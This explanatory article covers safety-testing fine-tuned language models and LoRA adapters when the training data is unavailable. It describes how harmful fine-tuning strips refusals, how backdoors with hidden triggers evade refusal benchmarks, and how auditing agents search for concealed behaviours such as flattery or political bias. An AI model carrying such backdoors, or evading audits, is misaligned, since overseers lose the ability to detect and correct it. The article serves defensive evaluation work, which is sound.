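# Safety testing of fine-tuned models and adapters without access to their training data

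## What the tester has, and what could be wrong with the model

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model, called the base model, further on a smaller, chosen set of data so that it does one job better or answers in a certain way. The base model's developers have usually trained it to refuse dangerous requests, such as those for working malware, and fine-tuning can weaken or remove those refusals. Someone therefore has to test the fine-tuned model before people rely on it, and that person often cannot see the fine-tuning data.

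Suppose a hospital wants a model to summarise doctors' notes, and an engineer there finds a promising adapter on Hugging Face, the main public hub for sharing AI models. An adapter is a small set of weights, the numbers a model learns in training, that is added to a base model. This one adapts a general base model to summarise notes. The engineer can download both, run the base model with and without the adapter, and put any question to either version. On the adapter's page, the maker describes the task but not the training data.

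The hub's own checks are of little use here. Hugging Face scans every file for malware, according to its *Malware Scanning* page, but an adapter can make a model answer dangerous questions without containing malware.

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) describes a tester who has the adapter's weights, the base model's weights, and the adapter's claimed task, and who can try any input. The tester lacks the training data, any knowledge of a hidden trigger, and any information about the maker beyond what the hub shows. In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) consider a harder case, in which the tester does not know the task either. This difference affects how results should be read, because a tester who knows the task can train a clean adapter for it and compare the suspect adapter with that one.

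### What fine-tuning changes

A language model consists mostly of weight matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. At each step, the model multiplies its current list of numbers, x, by a matrix W to get the next list. Fine-tuning changes W. The weight delta, ΔW, is the fine-tuned matrix minus the base matrix, so the fine-tuned model computes (W + ΔW)x where the base model computes Wx. The deltas contain everything the model learned from fine-tuning, good or bad.

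Full fine-tuning can change every entry, and the deltas then take up as much space as the model itself. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a much cheaper way, low-rank adaptation, which most makers of shared adapters now use. They leave W frozen and train two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the delta:

ΔW = BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million entries. In an adapter of rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Each has 65,536 entries, for a total of 131,072, which is 1/128 as many as W has. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general count as the rank times the sum of the number of inputs and the number of outputs. The product BA is a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so the adapter can shift every entry of W, but not independently, because every column of BA is a weighted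 sum of the same 16 columns of B.

Hu and colleagues start B at zero, so the model begins tuning as an exact copy of the base. They also multiply the product BA by a constant. Liu, Je and colleagues (2026), in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, call this constant s and write the update as sBA. A tester who rebuilds ΔW from the file has to include s, and can fold it into B to keep the shorthand ΔW = BA.

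A whole model has many such matrices, but the adapter stays small. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026), a rank-16 adapter for Google's Gemma 2 9B has 17,891,328 numbers, or 0.193% of the model. With GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file for one tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A small adapter can still be unsafe. Lelle produced adapters of this kind with hidden triggers, and so did Sun and colleagues.

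Since ΔW is a difference from one particular W, an adapter only makes sense on the base model it was trained for. The first thing to check, before any safety test, is therefore whether the adapter and base match. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) searched Hugging Face for adapters for two base models and took a sample of 80. Of the 62 that loaded, 41 (66%) belonged to a different base from the one searched for. Many of these 41 are presumably fine on their own base, and the hub's search ranking shaped the sample, so the 66% is closer to the chance of picking up the wrong file by searching than to a defect rate.

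The mistake is also hard to notice. One adapter in the study was made for Meta's Llama 3 but looked normal on ten short prompts when run on the slightly newer Llama 3.1. When Aharon and colleagues merged it into Llama 3.1 along with four sound adapters, the model's score on a set of maths problems was more than 22 percentage points lower than with the four alone. A safety test on the wrong base would measure a model that nobody meant to build. Passing the check doesn't show that an adapter is safe, though, because Aharon and colleagues note that an adapter can match its base and still carry a backdoor.

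### Why the data is missing

The simplest reason a tester lacks the training data is that nobody requires the uploader to provide it. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation says that a model's descriptive page should cover the training datasets and that uploaders can list them in the page's metadata, but it states no requirement. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) reports that of the 1,922,385 models on the hub in August 2025, 7.1% declared a training dataset in their metadata and 29.6% named a base model. Some of the rest are base models themselves, so the share naming a base model is higher among models that have one.

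Even when the uploader names a training dataset, the tester may not be able to find it. Jewitt and colleagues collected 12,514 different dataset references from models with at least one "like" and from the ancestors of those models. They could match 10,193 of them to a dataset on the hub. Even when there is a match, the tester has no independent way to confirm that the maker trained on that dataset, or that the maker used no other data.

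Developers disclose training data more often for more popular models, but such disclosure is declining. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of the hub's downloads, reports that models with disclosed training data accounted for over 79% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025.

Some owners have good reason to keep the data private. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) lists clinical notes, customer conversations and proprietary code as examples of the data adapters are often trained on. The hospital's engineer would hardly expect another hospital to publish its patients' notes so that outsiders could test a summariser. An owner can also encrypt the data before giving it to the company that runs the tuning, so even that company could not show a tester what the model learned from.

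### What could be wrong

Harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat for a single pass on Alpaca, a widely used public dataset for teaching models to follow ordinary instructions. Before and after tuning, they gave each model a fixed list of harmful requests and had GPT-4 judge the answers. The harmful response rate, which is the share of these requests that GPT-4 marked as answered harmfully, rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Tuning on Dolly, another dataset of ordinary instructions, did somewhat less damage.

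Higher learning rates and smaller batches also generally made Llama less safe, so two people can tune the same model on the same harmless data with different settings and get different levels of safety. A tester who knows which dataset was used would therefore still have to test the model.

Those two models are long out of date, but the effect is not limited to them. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several later studies that also found it, along with several proposed causes. For example, safety training may mainly affect the first few words of an answer, or it may depend on a small part of the weights. If either is right, a modest change in the wrong place could undo much of that training. Models that take in sound have the problem too. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless recordings raised the success rate of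 harmful requests from single digits to as much as 87.12%. That is the worst case, and the researchers had picked the recordings with a filter, so the figure doesn't show the usual effect of harmless data.

Other makers remove the safeguards on purpose and say so. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that training on only ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful response rate from 1.8% to 88.8%, at a cost of less than $0.20, and Llama's from 0.3% to 50.0%. (GPT-3.5 Turbo started from 5.5% in the Alpaca test, and Qi and colleagues attribute the difference to different system prompts.) The tuned models also answered many kinds of harmful request that the ten examples did not cover. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief on the same experiments, takes this as a sign that the tuning only removed the guardrails and taught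 the models nothing new.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 12,360 Hugging Face repositories associated with the removal of safeguards. Of these, 3,471 hold original "uncensored" models and 8,164 hold compressed copies. The search relied largely on keywords, so it would tend to miss models whose makers had removed the safeguards without saying so. An honest label tells a tester that the safeguards are gone. Models that have lost their label through repeated copying are more worrying, but a tester can still discover the removal by asking them a few harmful questions.

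A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase or condition, called the trigger. Otherwise the model acts normally. Qi and colleagues made a backdoored version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its harmful response rate was 4.2% on requests without the trigger, not far above the untouched model's 1.8%, and 63.3% on the same requests with the trigger. A tester who used only requests without the trigger would probably have approved it.

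Someone who weakened a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on harmless data may not know they did so, while someone who planted a backdoor knows what is wrong and may also know which tests will be run. A test that works well on accidental faults can therefore miss deliberate ones, and results on one kind of fault do not carry over to the other.

### What each kind of access allows

Some testers can only send questions to the model and read its answers. Customers of commercial tuning services are in this position. According to Qi and colleagues, the customer uploads a dataset, the vendor runs the tuning, and the customer gets a private connection to the new model but never its weights. An outside tester who uses that connection has only the model's answers.

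That is enough for a refusal benchmark, which is a fixed list of harmful requests like the one above, and for red-teaming, an open-ended search by people or AI agents for inputs that make the model misbehave. If the vendor also offers the base model, the tester can put the same questions to both and see what the tuning changed. These tests can catch weakened or missing safeguards. They can catch a backdoor only if someone happens to enter the trigger, or something close enough to set it off, and there are too many possible phrases to try them all.

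The hospital's engineer has readable weights and the base model, which is the best position a tester without data can be in. The engineer can still run every question-and-answer test, and can also compute ΔW, either by multiplying B and A or, if the maker has already merged the adapter into a full model, by subtracting the base weights. Some tests look for odd statistics in ΔW without running the model. Others run the tuned model and its base side by side and compare their internal activity, which researchers call model diffing. A backdoor has to be somewhere in the changed weights, so a tester might find signs of it without knowing the trigger. These methods depend on having the right base. With a merged model of unknown origin, the engineer would first have to work out which base weights to subtract.

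If the weights are encrypted, the tester may have the complete file but be unable to read them. An owner might encrypt the weights to let others use a tuned model without being able to copy it. Ordinary weight tests do not work here, because subtracting the base model's weights from encrypted ones reveals nothing. The tester can still run benchmarks and red-team the model if the arrangement lets them send questions and read the replies. Otherwise, they have to rely on someone who holds the key.

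### Counting a test's mistakes

Researchers judge such tests by trying them on models they already know to be harmful or harmless. Suppose a test gives each adapter a suspicion score, and a researcher runs it on seven adapters. The three harmful ones score 9, 8 and 4, and the four harmless ones score 6, 3, 2 and 1.

If the researcher flags everything above 5, the test catches two of the three harmful adapters, a detection rate of 67%. It also flags one of the four harmless ones, a false positive rate of 25%. (Some studies test the same model many times, and then the two rates count audits instead of models.) Raising the cut-off to 7 removes the false positive and leaves the detection rate at 67%. At 3.5, the test catches all three harmful adapters, but the false positive returns. A detection rate means little on its own, since a test that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%.

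The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on a cut-off. It is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Three harmful and four harmless adapters make twelve pairs, and the harmful adapter scores higher in eleven of them. In the other pair, the harmful adapter scores 4 and the harmless one scores 6. The AUC is therefore 11/12, or about 0.92.

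If that one harmful adapter had scored 7 instead of 4, the AUC would have been a perfect 1. With so few adapters, a single score can change the AUC that much, so a perfect AUC from a small trial is weaker evidence than it looks. The hospital's engineer also can't use the AUC to decide where to put the cut-off, because that depends on how much worse it is to let a harmful adapter through than to turn a good one away.

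## Measuring refusals before and after tuning

The simplest way to find out whether fine-tuning weakened a model's safeguards is to give the base model and the fine-tuned model the same harmful requests and compare how often each complies. The tester picks a refusal benchmark and runs both models on it with the same system prompt (the standing instructions that come before every conversation) and sampling settings. A judge then marks each answer as harmful or not, and the share marked harmful is that model's harmful response rate. The choices of benchmark, system prompt, sampling settings and judge can each move the result by several percentage points, and the change the tester is looking for may be no bigger than that.

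### Choosing the requests

Qi and colleagues built a benchmark called HEx-PHI for their 2023 experiments. It contains 330 requests, 30 in each of 11 categories based on the uses prohibited by OpenAI's and Meta's policies, such as malware, fraud and privacy violations. Researchers still use it, for example in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026). The even split lets a tester see which categories have weakened, but with only 30 requests in each, one answer changes a category's rate by more than three percentage points.

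None of HEx-PHI's 11 categories covers telling people whether they have a certain health condition, although OpenAI's policy at the time prohibited it. This gap matters to the hospital. SORRY-Bench, a 2025 benchmark with ten requests in each of 44 categories, includes unqualified medical advice. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) chose it for its breadth in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They also mention MedSafetyBench, which consists entirely of harmful medical requests.

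Another benchmark, StrongREJECT, accounts for answers that don't refuse but are still useless. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) argues that researchers often exaggerated how well their jailbreaks (inputs written to get past a model's refusals) worked. One reason is that a jailbroken model tends to become less capable, so it may agree to help and then say nothing of value. StrongREJECT's requests therefore call for specific harmful information, and its judge scores how useful the answer is. According to the instructions reprinted in *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), a comparison of such judges, the judge first decides whether the model explicitly refused, then rates how convincing and how specific the answer was, each from 1 to 5.

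The choice of requests can even determine whether tuning appears to make a model more or less safe. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, pooled 1,840 requests from four sets and tried them on small models that they had tuned on harmless data. After they tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on school maths problems, its harmful response rate was well below the base model's on the SORRY-Bench requests but above it on 500 requests from another collection, BeaverTails. The models and the judge were the same in both comparisons.

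A tester also needs harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect safety score, as Fraser and colleagues point out. A summariser that refuses any note mentioning an overdose would be little use to the hospital. To check for this kind of refusal, a tester can use XSTest, which includes 250 safe requests that resemble unsafe ones.

### Running both models alike

The system prompt alone can change the refusal rate, as it did for the untuned GPT-3.5 Turbo in Qi and colleagues' experiments, so the tuned and untuned models need to be tested with the same one. But Microsoft's customer guide, *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, warns that a tuned model might not perform as expected without the system message used in training, and someone who downloads an adapter may not know that message. The hospital's engineer should at least test with the system prompt the hospital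 plans to use.

Sampling is the other setting to fix. A language model normally picks each next word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely word. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four models 876 harmful requests at four temperatures, with five runs at each temperature. Each of the five runs used a different random seed (the number that determines the random choices). Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. At temperature 1, between 12.6% and 23.6% of requests got more than one label across the five runs, depending on the model.

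The figure was still 4.9% to 12.0% at temperature 0, where answers should not vary. Larsen suspects that tiny rounding differences in the graphics chips are the cause. At this temperature, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical answers to 73.4% of the requests, while Qwen 2.5 7B, from Alibaba, did so for only 17.6%. The judge also added some noise by occasionally giving different labels to identical answers.

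Asking once at temperature 0 is still fairly reliable. For Llama, with a larger Llama model as the judge, a single answer got the same label as the majority of the five runs 98.7% of the time, against 90.3% at temperature 1. But if the hospital's staff will use the model at a higher temperature, a test at 0 does not measure quite what they will see. Fraser and colleagues recommend testing at every setting that users can choose. At the higher temperatures, it helps to put each request to both models several times.

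### Telling a real rise from chance

Suppose the hospital's engineer uses HEx-PHI, and the judge marks 13 of the base model's 330 answers as harmful and 23 of the tuned model's. The rates are about 4% and 7%. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a rate p measured on n requests. For the difference between two independent runs, the squares of the two standard errors add up:

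√(0.04 × 0.96/330 + 0.07 × 0.93/330) ≈ 0.018

The rise of 0.03 is about 1.7 standard errors. If tuning had changed nothing, a gap at least this big in either direction would still occur about one time in eleven, so the engineer can't rule out chance. With the 1,840 requests that Vishnubhotla and colleagues used, the same rise would be about four standard errors, and chance would be a poor explanation.

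Very small tests can detect only large differences in refusal rate. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own results. Its refusal rates come from ten requests, so a measured rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 76%. Two runs of the same training recipe differed by 20 percentage points in refusal rate, a difference of two answers. Telling a rate of 50% from one of 40% would take several hundred requests.

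The calculation for the engineer's 330 requests throws away useful information, though. It treats the two runs as independent, when in fact both models answered the same requests. Some requests are harder to refuse than others, and a tuned model will often fail on the same ones as its base. The engineer can remove that shared difficulty by comparing the models request by request. Suppose the results look like this:

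| | Tuned model: harmful | Tuned model: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Base model: harmful | 12 | 1 |
| Base model: safe | 11 | 306 |

The totals are still 13 and 23. Both models got the same mark on 318 requests, so those requests don't show the direction of any change. On the other 12, the mark changed from safe to harmful 11 times and from harmful to safe once. If tuning had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and 12 changes would split 11 to 1 or more unevenly only about 0.6% of the time (McNemar's test). The paired results are therefore fairly strong evidence of a rise, even though the two totals alone could have differed by chance.

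How much the engineer gains depends on how many requests both models fail on. If they had both failed on only one, there would be 22 changes for the worse and 12 for the better. The difference of 10, divided by the square root of 34, is again about 1.7 standard errors, so the engineer would gain nothing. The comparison also produces a short list of answers to read.

### The same tuning, repeated

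These calculations apply to one finished model. Fraser and colleagues, at Canada's National Research Council, looked at how much the score changes when someone repeats the tuning. They tuned two base models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on two datasets of ordinary instructions, Dolly and Alpaca, cut to 14,624 examples each. They tuned each model on each dataset five times, with different seeds. Each run lasted five epochs, or full passes through the data, and they saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each epoch, which gave 100 checkpoints. Another 50 came from tuning Llama on its own answers to the same questions. They scored the checkpoints on SORRY-Bench.

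Tuning on Dolly or Alpaca made the models substantially more harmful in every case, but by varying amounts. In the most extreme case, Llama after four epochs on Dolly, the harmful response rate at temperature 0.7 was 73% with one seed and 82% with another. Scores also varied when the benchmark was run five times on the same model, generally more for tuned models than for base models. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased Llama's average rate, but the ranges for different seeds overlapped so much that someone testing only one tuned model might have found the opposite. Temperature made no visible difference for Mistral.

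The models tuned on their own answers were far less harmful than those tuned on the human-written ones. Fraser and colleagues take this to mean that the content or format of the data causes most of the damage, and the tuning process itself causes little. If they are right, a tester who can't see the data can't examine the main cause.

The hospital's engineer has a finished adapter, so its training seed is already fixed and the gap between 73% and 82% is not an error in measuring it. But the result applies only to that file, and the engineer has to test again if the maker retrains the adapter, even on the same data with the same settings. The gap may often be smaller than in Fraser and colleagues' worst case. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for each of three ways of tuning Qwen3-8B. Between seeds, the rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests differed by at most 2.3 points, and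 the rate of refusals of safe requests differed by up to 8 points.

Studies disagree about how training length affects safety. In all four combinations of model and dataset that Fraser and colleagues tested, the harmful response rate rose or stayed high as training went on. Vishnubhotla and colleagues, from the same institute, later found that safety generally got worse in the first epoch or two and then improved. By the end, their two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before tuning. They used mostly narrower datasets and a different judge, and they say the cause of the recovery is unclear. A tester therefore can't predict how safe an adapter will be from its maker's note that it was trained for five epochs.

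### Errors by the judge

Most studies use software to mark the answers, though a person could mark 660 by hand. The crudest judges search for typical refusal phrases. Others are language models trained for the job, such as Meta's Llama Guard 3, which flags unsafe content, and SORRY-Bench's own judge, which marks whether the tested model fulfilled the request.

A model can give a safe answer without refusing. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) applies both a detector of explicit refusals and Llama Guard to 91,090 answers, and their results differ on about a tenth of them. In 92% of those cases, the detector finds no refusal but Llama Guard rates the answer safe. In an example from Fraser and colleagues, a tuned Llama model was asked for insults to use on a relative at Easter dinner and replied with a gloomy remark about the economy, which SORRY-Bench's judge counted as fulfilling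 the request.

The two measures can also move in opposite directions. As Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B for longer on Alpaca, Llama Guard flagged fewer answers as harmful, while SORRY-Bench's judge classified more answers as compliant overall. Llama Guard is also less reliable on tuned models because it marks many incoherent answers as unsafe.

Two judges with identical instructions will also disagree. Larsen had Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku label the same 35,005 answers, and they agreed on 89.1%. Llama labelled 5.6% of the answers as full compliance and Claude labelled 8.3%. Changing the judge moved the rate by 2.7 points, nearly as much as the rise in the engineer's example. An engineer who compares the adapter's score with a published base-model score from a different judge could easily mistake that gap for damage from tuning.

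Using one judge for both models only partly helps. Suppose a judge misses 20% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. True rates of 4% and 7% then come out as 5.1% and 7.5%, so the measured rise is 2.3 points when the real one is 3. It is worse if the judge's error rates differ between the models. If tuning changes the style of the answers so that the judge wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, a tuned model whose true rate is still 4% will score 8%, and the engineer will see a rise that didn't happen. McNemar's test can't detect this, because it treats the marks as correct. The best remedy is probably to read both models' answers to every request whose mark changed. In the engineer's example, that means only 12 requests, or 24 answers.

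### The providers' own tests

Companies that sell fine-tuning run such tests themselves. Microsoft checks a customer's training data before tuning. Afterward, according to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, it simulates a conversation with the model to look for harmful content in four categories: violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds too much, the customer can't deploy the model and gets a message naming the categories it failed. Microsoft keeps only the result of whether the model can be deployed.

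That page describes the test for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old models, but the practice continues. Microsoft's current transparency note for its OpenAI models says tuned models go through additional evaluation, with preset thresholds that customers can't change. The fine-tuning guide says a customer who pauses a training job gets a usable checkpoint only after the safety evaluations. Customers can also test their own applications with a separate Microsoft tool, which uses one GPT-4o model to attack the application and another to label the results.

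OpenAI's test is broader. Its *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories in which the company assesses each tuned model, including self-harm instructions, illicit advice and sensitive data. Each category has its own pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks a model if too many examples in any category fail. It also tells customers to run their own evaluations. Neither company's description gives numerical thresholds, so customers can't tell from a pass what a model's harmful response rate is, or whether that rate rose.

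Fraser and colleagues saw OpenAI's test run in 2025, when they tuned GPT-4o-mini on the same two datasets. The log recorded about 13 minutes of checks against OpenAI's usage policies before the model became available. On average, the tuned models were safer than the base model, the reverse of the result for Llama and Mistral. Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI added safeguards during tuning or when the model answers. If the safeguards act when the model answers, an outside tester is measuring the whole service, and the weights alone might do worse. Despite the safer average, the tuned models gave some bad answers, including a death threat from the version tuned on Dolly, which the researchers never saw from the base model.

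Partway through the experiment, OpenAI flagged the team's account for generating political campaign material, almost certainly because of ten SORRY-Bench requests on political persuasion. The team dropped those ten and continued with the remaining 430. Anyone planning to run a refusal benchmark on a commercial service should probably ask the provider first.

A provider can also change its test without notice. In an undated post on OpenAI's forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reports that GPT-4.1 mini failed the safety checks after being tuned on a dataset that had passed earlier with the same seed and settings. A reply says OpenAI had rolled out an update to stop this from happening again. This is one customer's account, and the reply doesn't explain the cause, but the reply suggests the fault was on OpenAI's side and not in the data. Testers who run their own benchmark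 can avoid this problem by keeping the requests and the judge fixed, and rerunning the base model whenever either changes.

OpenAI's test will soon matter less because the company is closing its self-serve fine-tuning. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from anyone after January 6, 2027. Tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, which will happen on January 14 for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini.

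### Faults outside the list

A benchmark covers only the inputs its writers thought of. Both Canadian studies used only English requests, and a model might behave differently in another language. The format can matter too. Benchmark requests are mostly short and direct, while the hospital's summariser will receive long clinical notes. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest rewriting benchmark requests in the format of the task that the model was tuned for, which would make the test more like actual use.

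Rewriting the requests won't expose a backdoor unless they happen to include the trigger. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that the model may look completely benign without it. At the rates Qi and colleagues measured without the trigger, their backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo would give about eight more harmful answers to 330 requests than the untouched model. That difference is about 1.8 standard errors if the runs are treated as independent, so a tester could reasonably put it down to chance. Ten times as many requests would show that the rise was real, but would still not reveal the trigger.

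## Red-teaming the finished model, and what the data would add

A red-teamer uses the model's answers to choose the next question, whereas a benchmark's requests are fixed in advance. If the hospital's summariser left out an allergy when summarising one note, a red-teamer could give it ten more notes with the allergy in different places, which no general list of requests would include. Skilled people are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly give this work to auditing agents. These are language models with tools for examining another model and instructions to keep using them until they can report what they found. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, an early auditing agent found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had trained into test models.

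### How an audit proceeds

The agent guesses what might be wrong, asks the model a question to test the guess, and revises it based on the answer. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) include an audit report on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which they had tuned on 1,700 harmless texts, mostly in Kashmiri. The agent found nothing hostile in the data, then checked whether the tuned model still refused harmful requests. The model refused in English, but in Kashmiri it tried to answer questions about bombs and poison, mostly with gibberish. It also refused in German and French. The agent concluded that the weakness was limited to Kashmiri and gave the model a risk score of 4 out of 10.

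Other agents report a finding, such as "the model flatters its users", instead of a score. Scores make it easier to measure how often the agent is wrong. A finding is more useful to someone who wants to fix the model, but somebody has to check whether it is true.

### What each kind of access was worth

Egler and colleagues built their agent for companies that sell fine-tuning and have their customers' training data. They also ran it with some of its tools removed, so their results show how much worse a tester does without that data.

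The test set contains eight harmful fine-tunes of GPT models and five harmless ones. Most of the harmful models misbehave only under some condition, such as a particular system prompt, a request written in code, or a trigger. In one case, 99% of the training examples were harmless, and in another the data contained no visible sign of harm. All eight had already got past OpenAI's defences, so they are harder to catch than the models a tester would usually meet. The harmless models were trained on Alpaca, another set of helpful answers, protein data, the Kashmiri texts, and deliberately insecure code labelled as teaching material.

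The agent, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, audited each model 20 times with each set of tools and gave a score from 0 to 10 each time. That makes 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of harmless ones per set. The table gives the detection rate at three false positive rates. HEx-PHI is Qi and colleagues' refusal benchmark, and in the "adapted" version the agent could change the system prompt and rewrite the requests.

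| What the agent could use | Detected at 0% false positives | At 1% | At 5% | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| HEx-PHI | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Questions, data | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Questions, data, HEx-PHI | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
| Questions, data, adapted HEx-PHI | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
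| Questions, data, data summaries | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
| Questions, data, adapted HEx-PHI, summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| All of these and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

Only the top two rows apply to a tester without the data. Questioning alone was barely better than guessing. At a 1% false positive rate, the agent detected 1.4%. (That is not a whole number of audits out of 160, so Egler and colleagues probably interpolated between two cut-offs.)

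The plain benchmark did much better, at 19.4%. One likely reason is that it collects 330 answers, while the agent's audits typically lasted around 20 turns. Some of the harmful fine-tunes had also weakened the model's refusals generally, which is easier to detect with a long list of requests.

The hospital's engineer could use both questions and a benchmark, and could ask follow-up questions in the same conversation. Egler and colleagues report no result for using both tools without the training data, and their agent could not ask the models follow-up questions. The best result without the data may therefore be somewhat higher than 19.4%.

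### Why the data helped

Reading the data without running the model gave an AUC of 0.849, higher than either method of running the model without the data. Some datasets looked suspicious on their own. More importantly, the agent could use the data to decide what to ask the model. If the training examples all carried the same odd system prompt, the agent could put that prompt in front of harmful requests and see whether the model complied.

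The agent's reports on individual audits show how much difference this made. Each row below gives one model's harmful response rate on HEx-PHI, first in ordinary use and then under the condition the agent had found in the data.

| Harmful tuning | Ordinary use | With the condition from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Particular system prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.0% | 84.0% |
| Particular system prompt, GPT-4.1 | 0.7% | 31.3% |
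| 1% harmful examples, GPT-4.1 | 2.3% | 51.0% |
| Trigger phrase, GPT-4o | 6.3% | 40.3% |
| Requests in code, GPT-4.1 | 14.3% | 34.7% |

A tester without the data sees only the figures in the middle column. Untuned GPT-4.1 scored 5.3% in the audit of the Alpaca tuning, so two of these harmful models looked safer than their base. The harmless protein and Kashmiri tunings scored about 7%. Any cut-off low enough to catch those two harmful models would have flagged the harmless ones too.

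When only 1% of the data was harmful, the agent usually missed it if it looked at just a few lines. Egler and colleagues had a cheaper model read the whole dataset in chunks and summarize anything suspicious for the agent, which then detected this tuning. The agent had the most trouble with the tuning whose data showed no sign of harm. It still sometimes flagged that tuning, often because it mistook the wording of the training prompts for a jailbreak and tried similar wording on the model.

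Extra tools did not always help. When the agent could question the models as well as read the data, its AUC fell from 0.849 to 0.788. Egler and colleagues explain that an agent with more ways to probe a model also finds more small faults in harmless models.

### One false alarm in a hundred

The study's main result, a detection rate of 56.2% at a 1% false positive rate, depends on very few audits, because 1% of the 100 harmless audits is a single false alarm. Without the Python tool, the detection rate at 1% falls to 4.2%, although the AUC stays at 0.811 and the detection rate at 5% hardly changes. That drop is too large to come from losing Python alone, and probably happened because one or two other harmless audits got very high scores by chance and pushed the cut-off up. The detection rates at 5% and the AUCs are steadier, and by those measures the full set of tools is no better than several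 smaller ones.

One false alarm in 100 independent audits would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 0.03% to 5.4%. These audits were not independent, because they covered only five harmless models, 20 times each. Repeating an audit shows how much the agent's verdict on that model varies, but not how it would judge a sixth harmless model. The detection rates have the same weakness, since they come from only eight harmful models.

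The hospital has a particular reason to worry about this, because a harmless model tuned on clinical notes might well get high scores too. The harmless tuning closest to the hospital's work taught a model to link protein sequences to diseases, and the agent gave it high scores, including a 6 in one report. The agent objected that the model stated links to diseases briefly and with too much confidence, and that it analysed some questions about biological weapons that GPT-4.1 had refused.

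Some of these false alarms were arguably correct. Egler and colleagues counted the Alpaca tuning as harmless because nobody intended harm. But Alpaca had also weakened safeguards in Qi and colleagues' experiments, and in one audit the tuned model answered a lightly disguised request that the base model refused. For an engineer who wants to find accidental damage as well as sabotage, the study probably overstates the false positive rate, though its detection rates cover only deliberate harm.

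Pooling several audits made the scores more reliable. An agent read the results of ten separate audits, investigated further and gave a final score. When it could question the model and inspect the training data, this method detected 49.4% of harmful cases with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single audit. A single audit with those tools cost about $1, so ten cost about $10, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning. Egler and colleagues did not report the same experiment without the data, and pooling can't reveal a trigger that none of the ten agents found.

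Results also depend on the choice of agent. When it could both ask questions and use the training data, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6% of the harmful models at a 1% false positive rate, close to Sonnet 4's 20.3%. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B gave the harmless models suitably low scores but could not get the harmful ones to misbehave. All three agents are now old, and a newer one would presumably ask better questions. An adaptive attacker might also mislead the agent. Egler and colleagues tried this and failed, but they expect that a more sophisticated attacker could succeed.

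### Searching for a hidden behaviour

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that never sees the training data. They fine-tuned copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to each play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in almost any conversation. Others appear only with certain subjects or users. One model favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives Anthropic's researchers only praise.

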